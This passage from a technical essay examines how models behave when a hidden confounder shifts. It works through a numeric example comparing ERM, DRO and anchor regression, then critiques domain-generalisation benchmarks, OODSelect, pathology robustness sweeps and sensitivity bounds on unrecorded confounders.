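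| Generative invariance | None with one input; otherwise several environments | Inputs, at prediction time |

With one input, generative invariance recovers the causal slope from the averages. Since the error has mean zero, the average of Y is β times the average of X, and dividing one by the other gives β. The ordinary regression slope exceeds β by K divided by the variance of X, which then gives K. In a new environment, the prediction is

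βx + (K / new variance of X) × (x − new average of X).

This doesn't work in the original example, because the averages of X and Y are both zero. Suppose instead that V has mean 1. The averages of X and Y are then both 1, so β = 1. The regression slope is still 2 and the variance of X is 2, so K = 2. On test C, the variance of X rises to 11, and the method uses a slope of 1 + 2/11 = 13/11. This is the best slope for that test. Its risk is about 4.6, compared with 12 for ERM, and the analyst did not have to choose a radius or a penalty.

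On test B, the average of X rises from 1 to 4 and its variance stays at 2, so the same method predicts x + (x − 4) = 2x − 4. The correct prediction is 2x + 2, so the method's risk is 3 + 6² = 39, compared with 12 for ERM. K hasn't changed, but the error in the causal equation, 2U + e, now has a mean of 6 instead of zero. The method in effect treats the whole rise in X as a rise in V. A larger variance of U would violate the assumption about K as well.

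In an example from the medical trial SPRINT, García Meixide and Ríos Insua trained on data from two hospitals and predicted kidney function at a third from its patients' blood pressures alone. In their plot, the predictions are much better than those of least squares. This is encouraging, but we can't tell from one hospital how often the assumption about confounding holds.

Identifying β also depends on conditions that can easily fail. If the equation for Y contained an unknown constant, dividing the averages would give the wrong β in the single-environment version. With several inputs, the training environments' average inputs must vary in as many independent directions as there are inputs. When these conditions nearly fail, the original estimates become unstable. *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (García Meixide and Ríos Insua, 2025) develops a Bayesian version for such cases,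 in which the estimates move towards the analyst's prior assumptions instead. In simulations, its prediction intervals contained the true outcome about as often as they should. The intervals still assume stable confounding, so they are not reliable on test B.

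## When does a test set that shares the training confounder overstate robustness?

A test set overstates a model's robustness if the model's error depends on the hidden confounder, the confounder has the same relation to the inputs and the outcome in the test set as in training, and that relation will change in deployment in a way that increases the error. It can also rank models in the wrong order. Several popular benchmarks probably have this problem, but the usual way of detecting it can miss the problem or report it where it doesn't exist.

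Test A of the worked example is a shared-confounder test set. It doubles the average of X² but leaves U's relation to X and Y as it was. Test B raises the mean of U from 0 to 3. Three models from earlier sections have these risks:

| Model | Slope | Training | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Wasserstein DRO, radius 0.5 | 1.54 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 22.7 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 19 | 2.82 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 4.6 |

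ERM ranks first on test A and seems to perform no worse under a large shift. On test B, its risk is four times as high, and anchor regression moves from last place to first.

ERM was certain to win on test A. If P(Y | X) doesn't change, neither does the best prediction at each value of X, and ERM converges to that prediction given enough data and a flexible enough model. Any method that predicts something else does worse. A test like this can therefore measure what a robust method costs, but it can't measure what the method protects against. (With few data a robust method can still win, but only because it overfits less.)

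### When the conditions hold

A model's error can depend on the confounder even if the model does not use it. For example, the causal slope does not use the information that X contains about U, yet its risk rises from 7 on test A to 41 on test B.

The change also has to raise the model's risk. If U were zero for every household in the new environment, ERM's risk there would be 2, and test A would overstate it.

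Test A is a fair test if the model will be used where U keeps its old relation to X and Y. ERM's risk there is 3, while anchor regression has a risk of 5.7 and gives protection that isn't needed. Nobody can tell from a benchmark alone whether it overstates robustness, because the answer depends on where the model will be used.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a model with two inputs, one of which is useful only because it shares a confounder with the outcome. In a second environment, the confounder's effect on that input changes sign. ERM's mean squared error there was about 18 times its training error, and the ratio didn't shrink with more data. A test set from the training environment would not have revealed this increase. Because the simulation changes the confounder's effect, it isn't a confounder shift in the strict sense, but such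 a test set overstates robustness for the same reason.

Comparing how much performance different models lose can help identify a learned shortcut. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), which concerns systems that detect faked speech, distinguishes shortcuts from ordinary domain shift. Domain shift hurts almost every model, whereas a shortcut that fails hurts only the models that rely on it. In the table above, the risk of Wasserstein DRO rises almost sevenfold on test B, while that of anchor regression barely changes. Similar increases for both would have suggested that the test cases were just harder.

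### New places with much the same confounder

Many benchmarks hold out a whole hospital or region, but a new place may differ too little in U to matter. In the version of the example used for anchor regression, the regional averages of U have mean 0 and variance ½. In a new region where U averages a, the risk is

a² + 2.5 for ERM, and about 0.03a² + 4.3 for anchor regression with γ = 19.

Anchor regression is better only if a is more than about 1.37 away from zero, which is true of about one region in 19. ERM would therefore win about 95% of the time in a benchmark that held out regions of this kind at random, even though U differs between all of them. ERM is the right choice for someone who expects more regions like these, but choosing it based on this benchmark would be a mistake for a region where U averages 3, as on test B.

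### What a test needs to expose a harmful correlation

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many widely used domain generalisation benchmarks can't measure what they were built to measure. Domain generalisation is the field that trains models to work in domains absent from the training data. Much of its work tries to stop models from relying on spurious correlations, which are associations that help in training but fail elsewhere.

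Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), a university article about the paper, explains that a benchmark is misspecified if models that use every correlation in the training data still do well on its test data. Its example is a model trained to find collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to look for the tube. If the test images include the same tubes, the model looks good. It could then miss the patients whom nobody has treated yet. (A tube is a consequence of the diagnosis and not a confounder, but it misleads the evaluator in the same way.)

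The 2024 workshop paper *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives two cases in which a test can expose a model's reliance on a non-causal correlation. Either the correlation reverses in the test data, or its signal becomes sufficiently weak relative to the noise.

In the worked example the exact threshold is easy to find. Let d be the extra slope that a model adds to the causal slope of 1, and let s be the extra slope that would be best in the test data, which is the average of X(Y − X) divided by the average of X². Expanding the squared error gives

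risk with the extra slope − risk without it = E[X²] × d × (d − 2s).

ERM has d = 1, so its extra slope does harm exactly when s is below ½. This happens when the correlation loses more than half its strength, even if it doesn't reverse.

| Test | s | ERM's risk | Causal slope's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| U's effect on Y falls from 2 to 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| C (variance of V rises to 10) | 0.18 | 12 | 5 |
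| U's effect on Y becomes −2 | −1 | 11 | 5 |
| B | 1.82 | 12 | 41 |

A benchmark like the second row contains a real change in a non-causal correlation and still rewards models for using it.

This standard misses the rise in ERM's risk in Test B. The risk quadruples, but ERM still outperforms the causal slope because the rise in U makes the extra slope even more useful. The conditions identify tests that expose reliance on a weakened or reversed correlation. A benchmark does not need a confounder shift to meet them, and even a severe shift does not guarantee that it will.

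### Accuracy on the line

Salaudeen and colleagues' main evidence against existing benchmarks is a pattern called accuracy on the line. When researchers train many models on the same data and plot each one's accuracy in a new domain against its accuracy in the training domain, the points often fall close to a rising line. Before plotting, they apply a probit transform to the accuracies, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. *Accuracy on the Line*, the 2021 paper by Miller, Taori and colleagues that named the pattern, reported it for photographs, satellite images and wildlife pictures, among others.

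Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a benchmark is probably misspecified if, across models, accuracy in the training domain has a strong positive correlation with accuracy on the test. If relying on a spurious correlation lowers test accuracy, models that rely on it more should do better in the training domain and worse on the test, so the strong positive correlation shouldn't appear. Many people took this pattern as good news, since it suggests that the way to improve accuracy in new domains is to improve it in the old one.

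In the example, a group of models with different slopes shows how this works and where it breaks down.

| Slope | Training | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 4.1 | 5.3 | 31.7 | 4.7 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 23.8 | 5.8 |
| 1.75 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 17.2 | 8.2 |
| 2 (ERM) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 23.8 |

Among the first four models, those with lower training risk have lower risk on test A and higher risk on test C, as the argument implies, but they also have lower risk on test B. The fifth model breaks this pattern, because it does worse than ERM in training and much better on test B. Without it, someone might conclude that test B contained no dangerous shift.

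Even test C can show accuracy on the line. As the slope rises from 0 to 1, risk falls from 11 to 5 in training and from 20 to 5 on test C. The argument from accuracy on the line therefore assumes that the models differ mainly in how much they use the spurious correlation. If some models are worse at everything, the line can appear anyway.

The absence of a line is also hard to interpret. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data and nuisance features together can be enough to destroy the line, and its workshop version reports that the correlation can even become negative. Stanford HAI's article treats benchmarks without the line as well specified, which is too strong a conclusion if noise can also remove the line.

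### Which benchmarks fail

Salaudeen and colleagues applied their test to datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, two standard collections, and found that most state-of-the-art benchmarks have accuracy on the line. Salaudeen and a different group of co-authors later measured correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 for seven standard test sets, all of which fail by this criterion. These test sets cover chest X-rays, tumour slides from two hospitals, wildlife photographs, two collections of everyday objects and online comments.

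The clearest example comes from ColoredMNIST, an artificial dataset of handwritten digits coloured so that colour predicts the label. The association is strong and positive in two of its domains (+90% and +80%) and reversed in the third (−90%). *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that the baseline methods were accurate in the two positive domains and poor in the reversed one. Adding another domain with a positive association (+70%) left that gap in place, but adding one with a negative association (−80%) brought accuracy in the worst domain much closer to accuracy in the typical one. The training data then contained an example of the reversal, so the same test became far less demanding.

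Invariant methods can also outperform ERM on ColoredMNIST. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports test accuracies of 69% for ERM, 72% for IRM and 82% for a reference model that saw the digits in grey, using 500 training images. With 2,000 images, the accuracies were 90%, 91% and 93%. IRM's lead over ERM is about as large as the typical variation between the five runs, so it is only modest evidence for IRM. The grey model's lead is much clearer and shows that relying on colour lowers accuracy on this test.

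According to Stanford HAI's article, the team found that spurious correlations were a concern in Civil Comments, a collection of about two million comments from news sites. Yet the correlation on the standard test set is 0.98. A dataset can contain harmful correlations that don't show up in its usual average score.

### Looking inside the average

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find such cases. (Out-of-distribution, or OOD, data come from a domain that was not in training.) It works as follows:

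1. Train between 710 and 4,200 models on the same training domains, with different architectures, settings and pretraining.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out data from those domains, and record which OOD examples it classifies correctly.
3. Choose a subset size, then search for the subset of OOD examples on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with training-domain accuracy.
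4. Repeat for other sizes.

The search gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, because checking every subset would take far too long. It also penalises any difference between their total and the chosen subset size. The search uses 60% of the models to find the subset and 20% to choose its settings. The reported correlation comes from the remaining 20%.

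Salaudeen and colleagues treat correlations between −0.3 and 0.3 as weak. For each dataset, the next table gives the largest subset they list whose correlation is −0.3 or lower. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

| Test set | Correlation, all examples | Largest negative subset | Correlation there | Rank correlation there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
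| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife photographs | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Objects drawn as sketches (PACS) | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

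Smaller subsets often have much stronger negative correlations. For 30,000 chest X-rays, both measures are −0.99. (For the subset of 55,000, a figure in the same paper gives −0.60 instead of −0.46.)

Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that outliers don't explain the results. That holds for most of the datasets, but the rank correlation is positive for the sketches and the slides from hospital 5, so a few unusual models may be producing the negative figure there. The search can also fail. For hospital 4 it found a correlation of −0.91 with 1,000 slides and −0.99 with 5,000, but 0.07 with 2,500. There may therefore be larger negative subsets than those in the table.

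### Could the selection create the pattern?

A search through enough subsets will find some with a negative correlation by luck. Testing on held-out models is a good guard against this, because a subset that only fit quirks of the first models shouldn't show the same correlation on new ones. In a stricter check, where the new models came from different architecture families, the correlations were weaker but the conclusion was the same. Random subsets, especially larger ones, mostly kept the full set's positive correlation.

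Label errors could still explain the negative correlation. Suppose the task has two classes and some test images have the wrong label. A better model recognises what those images show more often, so it gets marked wrong on them more often. The negative correlation would then appear in every new group of models, whatever their architecture, even without a spurious correlation.

Label errors wouldn't even have to be common to produce a large subset. Imagine 1,000 test images. Every model gets 700 of them right. Another 200 have correct labels, and a model gets a fraction q of them right, where q measures its quality. The last 100 have wrong labels, so the same model scores 1 − q on them. Then

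accuracy on all 1,000 = (700 + 200q + 100(1 − q))/1,000 = 0.8 + 0.1q,

which rises with quality. Leave out the 200, and

accuracy on the other 800 = (700 + 100(1 − q))/800 = 1 − 0.125q,

which falls. So 80% of the test set shows the inverse pattern because of 100 bad labels. The 700 easy images add to the size of the subset and contribute nothing to the correlation. For the same reason, the chest X-ray result doesn't show that better models do worse on 77% of patients. It shows that they do worse on the average of a group that large, and a minority within it may be responsible.

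To address the concern about noise, Salaudeen and colleagues also selected the examples that models most often got wrong, and found correlations near zero. I don't think this settles the concern. For the smaller X-ray subsets, the correlation is exactly 0.00, probably because every model fails on every image, so accuracy doesn't vary between models. For somewhat larger subsets, it reaches −0.44.

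The results for vision-language models are more helpful. These models were not specifically trained on the benchmark's training domains, and their accuracy on the selected examples correlated with their accuracy on those domains at 0.62 to 1.00. If wrong labels were the only explanation, the better vision-language models should have done worse on the selected examples too. But a model that gives nearly the same answer to every image would have similar accuracy on both sets, which could also produce a high correlation.

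Patient information also gives some support. "Pleural Other", which covers conditions in the lining around the lungs, applies to 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of all the test X-rays, while the share with no finding is almost the same (39% and 38%). In the wildlife data, the selected photographs tend to be infrared or show partly hidden animals, and the excluded ones look more like the training photographs. AI models asked to describe the selected images gave inconsistent results.

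I am convinced that the averages hide groups on which better models do worse, at least for the X-rays and the comments. It is less clear whether spurious correlations are the cause. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in the preprint's abstract that the positive correlation is "often" an artifact of averaging, then softened this to "can be" in the published abstract. A stronger test would define the subset by something other than the models' mistakes, such as a diagnosis or a type of camera, and look for the same pattern in new images that fit the definition.

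### Testing against the shift a method assumes

Robust methods can also look better than they are if their authors test them on the kind of change the methods were designed for. Wasserstein DRO loses to ERM on both test A and test B, but suppose the test instead adds measurement noise to X, as in the earlier example of perturbed inputs. If the noise has variance w, it adds wb² to the risk, so the risks are

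3 + 4w for ERM, and about 3.43 + 2.36w for Wasserstein DRO with radius 0.5.

The robust model performs better whenever w is above about 0.26. An experimenter who keeps adding noise until the methods separate will always find that DRO is better, because a smaller slope predicts better when X is noisy, and DRO produces a smaller slope. The experiment is sound evidence about noisy inputs but has little value as evidence about new hospitals or states.

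The two experiments in which Zhu and colleagues' kernel DRO beat ordinary training were of this type, since both tested perturbed inputs.

Anchor regression's win on test B is equally suspect, because γ = 19 exactly matches the size of that shift. Kostin and colleagues' gene experiment was better designed in this respect. Some of its test cells had interventions that anchor regression could not be tuned for, and the ranking of the methods was reversed on those cells.

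### Why does ordinary training do so well on benchmarks?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced DomainBed in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* and found that carefully implemented ERM matched or beat specialised methods across the benchmark's seven datasets. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the earlier reported gains to inconsistent evaluation. Pretraining may also contribute. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that DomainBed's protocol doesn't properly address pretrained weights, which could leak information about a supposedly unseen domain into the model.

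Two more fundamental explanations have opposite implications. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that the benchmarks leave harmful correlations intact, so methods that avoid those correlations lose predictive performance without gaining anything in return. If so, better tests would show that at least some of these methods work. Reddy and colleagues think confounders do shift in the benchmarks, and that invariant methods lose because they discard inputs that carry information about the confounder. If so, better tests wouldn't help these methods.

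ERM can lead in both situations. On test A it beats anchor regression by 3 to 5.7. On test B, ERM with five proxies scores 2.31, while anchor regression on X alone scores 4.6. The final ranking therefore can't tell the explanations apart, but two other measurements can, at least in the example:

| Measurement | Correlations intact (test A) | Confounder shifts (test B) |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in training risk if ERM loses its one proxy | 0.67 | 0.67 |
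| Rise in test risk if ERM loses its one proxy | 0.67 | 5.67 |
| Fall in test risk from refitting on test data, without the proxy | 0 | 9 |
| The same, with the proxy | 0 | 4 |

If the confounder has shifted, proxies matter more in the new environment than in the old one, and refitting there helps.

The evidence from tabular data about people looks more like the right-hand column. In Reddy and colleagues' comparison, restricting XGBoost to causal inputs reduced its accuracy more in new environments than in the training ones. Zeng and colleagues found that refitting on a few labelled people from a new state helped most where performance had been worst. Neither result is decisive, because a covariate shift could produce the first by making the cases that need the extra inputs more common, and the second shows only that P(Y | X) changed, not why.

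For images, Salaudeen and colleagues' explanation seems more plausible, because the correlations across models are so high and people almost everywhere label the same object the same way. Both sides may be right about their own data. But OODSelect suggests that some harmful correlations do change in these benchmarks and that averaging hides the change.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* raises a third possibility, that invariant methods could fail even on a well-specified test because they can't learn to remove the spurious signal. An algorithm can learn to remove it in ColoredMNIST, where the signal is simple and changes a lot between domains. In DomainBed's more realistic datasets, the signals are subtle and high-dimensional, and the conditions for learning to remove them may not hold.

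Separating these explanations properly would require data in which the confounder U was recorded but hidden from the models. Resampling could then change how common each value of U is without changing the distribution of cases within each value. If ERM leads only while the mix of U values stays close to the training mix, the benchmarks have overstated its robustness. If it keeps its lead as the mix changes but loses it when the proxies are removed, Reddy and colleagues are right. If a method given the true value of U during training does well where the invariant methods don't, the problem is learning what to remove. The food-stamp data would be a reasonable place to start, because the states' income limits are public and an analyst could match them to each household.

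## How can robustness be tested when the confounder was never recorded?

No test can directly measure robustness to a shift in a confounder that nobody recorded. Evaluators can instead vary a recorded stand-in for it, create a confounder by leaving out some of the data, test the model at another institution, or calculate how much harm an unrecorded confounder of a given strength could do. With a stand-in or a created confounder, the evaluator controls the shift, but only in a variable that someone thought to record. Another institution may introduce confounders nobody thought of, but the evaluator usually can't tell whether it has. A calculated bound covers unrecorded confounders but depends on how strong the evaluator assumes they are.

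### Varying a recorded stand-in

Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and AI models can usually identify which hospital an image came from. If one hospital supplies mostly images of tumours and another mostly images of healthy tissue, a model can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. The hospital's name is a proxy for differences in staining, scanning and tissue preparation that the dataset doesn't record separately.

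Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, tested models pretrained on large numbers of tissue images. These foundation models turn each image into a list of numbers that a simpler model can use. The protocol came from Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*:

1. Freeze the foundation model and train a linear classifier on its output to predict the tissue class.
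2. Repeat this with training sets in which tissue class and medical centre are more and more closely linked.
3. Measure accuracy on balanced test data, both from the training centres and from centres the classifier has not seen.

Cramér's V measures the link between centre and class, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Suppose the training set has 100 tumour and 100 normal images, and each of two centres supplies 100 images. At V = 0, each centre supplies 50 of the tumour images. At V = 0.5, one supplies 75 and the other 25, and at V = 1, one supplies all 100. The class and centre totals never change, so a smaller training set or a rarer class can't explain a fall in accuracy.

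Kömen and colleagues' summary measure averages the percentage fall in accuracy from its level at V = 0. Grisi and colleagues point out that this can hide a complete failure. In a two-class task, drops from 60% to 50% and from 95% to 79.2% are both falls of about 17%, but the first leaves accuracy at chance. Their measure divides the fall by the amount by which accuracy exceeded chance at V = 0, which gives losses of 100% and 35%, and averages the result over the range of V.

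They report this measure for four models that process whole slides, using prostate biopsies from two centres for training and a third source as the unseen centre:

| Model | Change at training centres | Change at unseen centre |
|---|---|---|
| MOOZY | −6.5% | +4.8% |
| PRISM | −7.8% | −8.3% |
| TITAN | −18.9% | −12.6% |
| Prov-GigaPath | −24.5% | −10.7% |

MOOZY's lead warrants some caution because its pretraining data included the public collection that supplied the training centres' biopsies. The results from the unseen centre are also harder to interpret, because Prov-GigaPath's accuracy there was only 54.8% at V = 0 and could not fall much further.

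For 20 models that process small image patches, Grisi and colleagues also measured reliance on the centre without training a classifier. For each patch, they took the average distance to the five nearest patches of the same class from other centres (d₁), and to the five nearest patches of a different class from the same centre (d₂). The margin is

(d₂ − d₁)/(d₂ + d₁),

which is negative when the centre matters more than the tissue. These are some of the results for lymph-node patches from two centres:

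| Model | Median margin | Patches with a margin of zero or less |
|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.19 | 9.2% |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.05 | 31.5% |
| UNI | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Hibou-L | −0.44 | 99.3% |

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed most of this, because CONCH and Hibou-L both identified tumours with about 97% accuracy when each patch was given the majority label of its nearest neighbours. Across the 20 models and three datasets, models with higher margins lost less accuracy as V rose. The rank correlations were 0.88 to 0.93 at the training centres and 0.64 to 0.85 at unseen centres.

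This is good evidence about reliance on the medical centre, but Grisi and colleagues acknowledge that the margin can't detect a confounder that nobody has labelled. The sweep also isn't strictly a confounder shift, because it changes how closely centre and class are linked while keeping each centre's share of the data fixed.

An imperfect proxy can also make a shift look less harmful than it is. In the worked example, suppose an evaluator has the proxy S = U + N and resamples the test data until the average of S has risen by 3, with its variance unchanged. Half the variation in S is noise, so the average of U rises by only 1.5. ERM's risk rises from 3 to 3 + 1.5² = 5.25, whereas a rise of 3 in U (test B) raises it to 12. The evaluator would have to raise the average of S by 6 to reproduce test B, and hardly any cases have values of S that high.

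### Creating a confounder by biased sampling

An evaluator can also use a recorded variable to decide which cases to keep, then hide it from the model. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) did this with gender in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*. One of their tasks was to predict deaths in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive-care records. They dropped patients at random so that 60% to 80% of the remaining men and 5% to 15% of the remaining women in each training region had died. In the test region, 10% of the remaining men and 50% of the remaining women had died.

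Zhang and colleagues measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, where guessing gives 0.5. ERM scored 0.879 on the original data and 0.766 on the resampled data with gender hidden. Seven specialised methods, including group DRO and IRM, scored between 0.750 and 0.782 on the resampled data. When the researchers repeated the test with models that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, ERM scored 0.640 and the others 0.571 to 0.653. These scores are from models tuned on the training regions or hospitals. Tuning on a separate environment with a weaker link to gender did not produce a consistent winner either.

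The models still used gender when it was left out of their inputs, because other inputs carry information about it. Including it made performance worse in the intensive-care data, where ERM's score fell to 0.652. The link between gender and death had reversed, so a model given gender as an input made more confident mistakes.

The reversal is also the experiment's main limitation. Zhang and colleagues changed the death rate within each gender, so both the proportion of men and the relation between the confounder and the outcome changed. Dropping cases according to gender alone would create a confounder shift in the strict sense. The shift was also extreme, since only about 11% of the original patients died.

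Later work has used milder versions of the test and found larger differences between pretrained models than Zhang and colleagues found between training methods. The pathology sweep strengthens the link in steps, and the average loss at the training centres was almost four times as large for Prov-GigaPath as for MOOZY. Kömen and colleagues found robustness problems in all 20 models they tested. Choosing a more robust model and correcting its output considerably reduced the risk of serious diagnostic errors but didn't eliminate it. The studies used different data and measures, so they only suggest that the choice of pretrained model may matter more than the training objective.

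### Testing at another hospital

External validation (testing a model on data from another institution) can expose confounders that nobody thought to vary. The best-known example is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), in which Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. Its AUROC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two institutions but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

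The internal score was misleading because the internal test set shared a confounder with the training data, namely the institution each X-ray came from. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health, and networks could identify the institution for more than 99.9% of the X-rays. Ranking the X-rays by institution alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the internal test.

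Zech and colleagues then resampled the data to control this link. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one institution as at the other, internal scores were higher than with a balanced training set, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. This is stronger evidence than the first comparison, which could also reflect harder cases in Indiana.

Testing a model at an outside hospital can fail to reveal its reliance on a hidden confounder if both hospitals follow the same practices. Suppose two hospitals each take half their X-rays with a portable machine, which they use for their sickest patients. At both, 30% of the portable X-rays and 5% of the others show pneumonia. A model that detects only which type of machine was used has an AUROC of about 0.72 at either hospital, so external validation shows no drop in performance. At a third hospital that chooses machines for reasons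 unrelated to illness, the same model has an AUROC of 0.5. Shared labelling practices can have the same effect. If radiologists at both hospitals tend to record pneumonia whenever the referral note mentions a fever, a model that has learned to predict fever will look accurate at both.

Zhang and colleagues found that holding out one region barely tested robustness. On the original intensive-care data, ERM trained on other US regions scored 0.879 in the South, while a model trained in the South scored 0.852. But for X-rays, they held out the only hospital outside the United States, and ERM scored 0.718 for pneumonia, compared with 0.841 for a model trained on that hospital's own data.

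Training a second model on local data helps show whether the outside cases are simply harder, but it doesn't show which mechanism changed.

### Bounding an unrecorded confounder

The marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, limits how strongly an unrecorded confounder can affect who receives a treatment. Suppose caseworkers decide who gets housing, and an analyst wants to predict who would return to homelessness without it. The records show that outcome only for people who were not housed. If caseworkers prioritize people who say in conversation that they are in danger, the people left unhoused will tend to be safer than housed people with the same survey answers. The distribution of the confounder therefore differs between the training data and the population the predictive model is for.

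Let p be the chance of being left unhoused given the survey answers, and z the chance given those answers and the confounder. The model assumes

1/Γ ≤ [p/(1 − p)] / [z/(1 − z)] ≤ Γ.

If Γ = 1, the confounder does not affect who gets housing. If Γ = 3, it can multiply or divide the odds of being left unhoused by at most 3.

If 100 people give identical survey answers, 50 get housing, and 20 of the other 50 return to homelessness, the standard estimate of the return rate for all 100 is 40%. The usual method, inverse propensity weighting (IPW), produces this estimate by giving each unhoused person a weight of 1/p = 2. With Γ = 3, z can be anywhere from 25% to 75%, so the weights can range from 4/3 to 4, but they must still add up to 100.

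The estimated risk is highest when the 30 people who did well get the lowest weight, 4/3. They then represent 40 people, and the 20 who did badly represent the other 60, with a weight of 3 each, so the risk could be as high as 60%. If those who did badly get the lowest weight instead, the risk could be as low as about 27%.

| Γ | Possible risk among all 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 1.5 | 33% to 50% |
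| 2 | 30% to 55% |
| 3 | 27% to 60% |
| No limit | 20% to 70% |

An evaluator can use the same calculation to test a model. If the 20 people were instead those whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly, the model's error rate for the whole group would lie in the same ranges. The evaluator could report that the error rate stays below 50% for any Γ under 1.5, but couldn't determine from the data whether the true Γ is under 1.5.

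Edmonds, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders*, use these limits to train a model. Their method fits a score to the worst weights in an uncertainty set with four conditions:

- The weights must scale the untreated group up to the size of the whole population.
- The weighted distribution of recorded characteristics must lie within a small Wasserstein distance of the population's.
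- Each weight must respect the limit set by Γ.
- Past decisions must have been at least as good, on average, as decisions based only on the records. Edmonds and colleagues call this historical rationality.

The Wasserstein distance has a different job here from the one it had in the earlier ball methods. It rules out weights that contradict the known distribution of X, and Γ controls the amount of protection. Suppose half the population has X = 1, half has X = −1, and half of each group is untreated. With Γ = 2, weights of 2.5 and 1.5 satisfy the size condition but imply that 62.5% of the population belongs to one group. The Wasserstein condition excludes them. (The paper's own illustration uses weights of 4 and 4/3, which average 2.67 instead of the required 2, so they would fail the size condition too.)

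The assumption of historical rationality determines which direction of error the method protects against. In the housing example, it raises the lower limit from 27% to 40% at Γ = 3, because caseworkers who used their extra knowledge well would have left the safer people unhoused. The assumption matters most for groups already estimated to be at high risk, because fitting to the worst case pulls predictions towards 50%, where a confident mistake is impossible. If the standard estimate were 60%, the range without the assumption would be 40% to 73% and the robust prediction would be 50%. With the assumption, the prediction would stay at 60%.

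### Did the robust risk scores work?

Edmonds and colleagues took 15 public datasets in which they knew every outcome and simulated treatment decisions that depended on those outcomes. A parameter γ set the strength of the confounding. At γ = 1, among people with the same records, those who would do well without treatment had about 7.4 times the odds of being left untreated as those who would do badly. At γ = 2, the factor was about 55.

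The table gives the average gap between predicted and actual risk, in percentage points, with Γ set in advance to these factors. "Γ limit only" omits the Wasserstein and rationality conditions. The doubly robust method combines IPW with an outcome model. Despite its name, it does not protect against unrecorded confounders.

| γ | IPW | Doubly robust | Γ limit only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
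| 1 | 14.6 | 13.9 | 15.0 | 12.1 |
| 1.5 | 20.1 | 18.7 | 16.0 | 14.5 |
| 2 | 25.3 | 23.5 | 16.3 | 16.7 |

The paper's headline result, a reduction of up to 28.9% compared with traditional methods, comes from the last row, where the simpler robust method did slightly better than the full one. At that level of confounding, the full method's predictions were barely better than giving everyone a risk of 50%, as measured by log-likelihood, and IPW's were worse than that.

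The improvement in ranking was smaller. A risk score is mainly useful for deciding who comes first, and at γ = 2 the rank correlation with the best possible score rose only from 0.489 for IPW to 0.503. With no confounding to protect against, the full method with Γ set to 7.4 had a larger gap between predicted and actual risk than IPW, at 10.9 points compared with 6.1.

In a further experiment, the assumed direction was wrong because past decision-makers consistently favoured the people who needed help least. The full method's gap was 14.9 points, compared with 13.7 for IPW and 11.1 for the method without the rationality condition. The method therefore needs a reasonable guess about both the strength of the confounding and how decision-makers used the missing information. The simulations supplied the strength, but a housing agency would have to rely on expert judgement to estimate it.

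### Searching for the worst shift in a chosen mechanism

*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) describes how to search for harmful shifts when many variables are recorded. The evaluator chooses which causal mechanisms may change, describes each change with a few parameters, and limits how large the changes can be. The method then searches within those limits for the combination of changes that raises the model's loss most.

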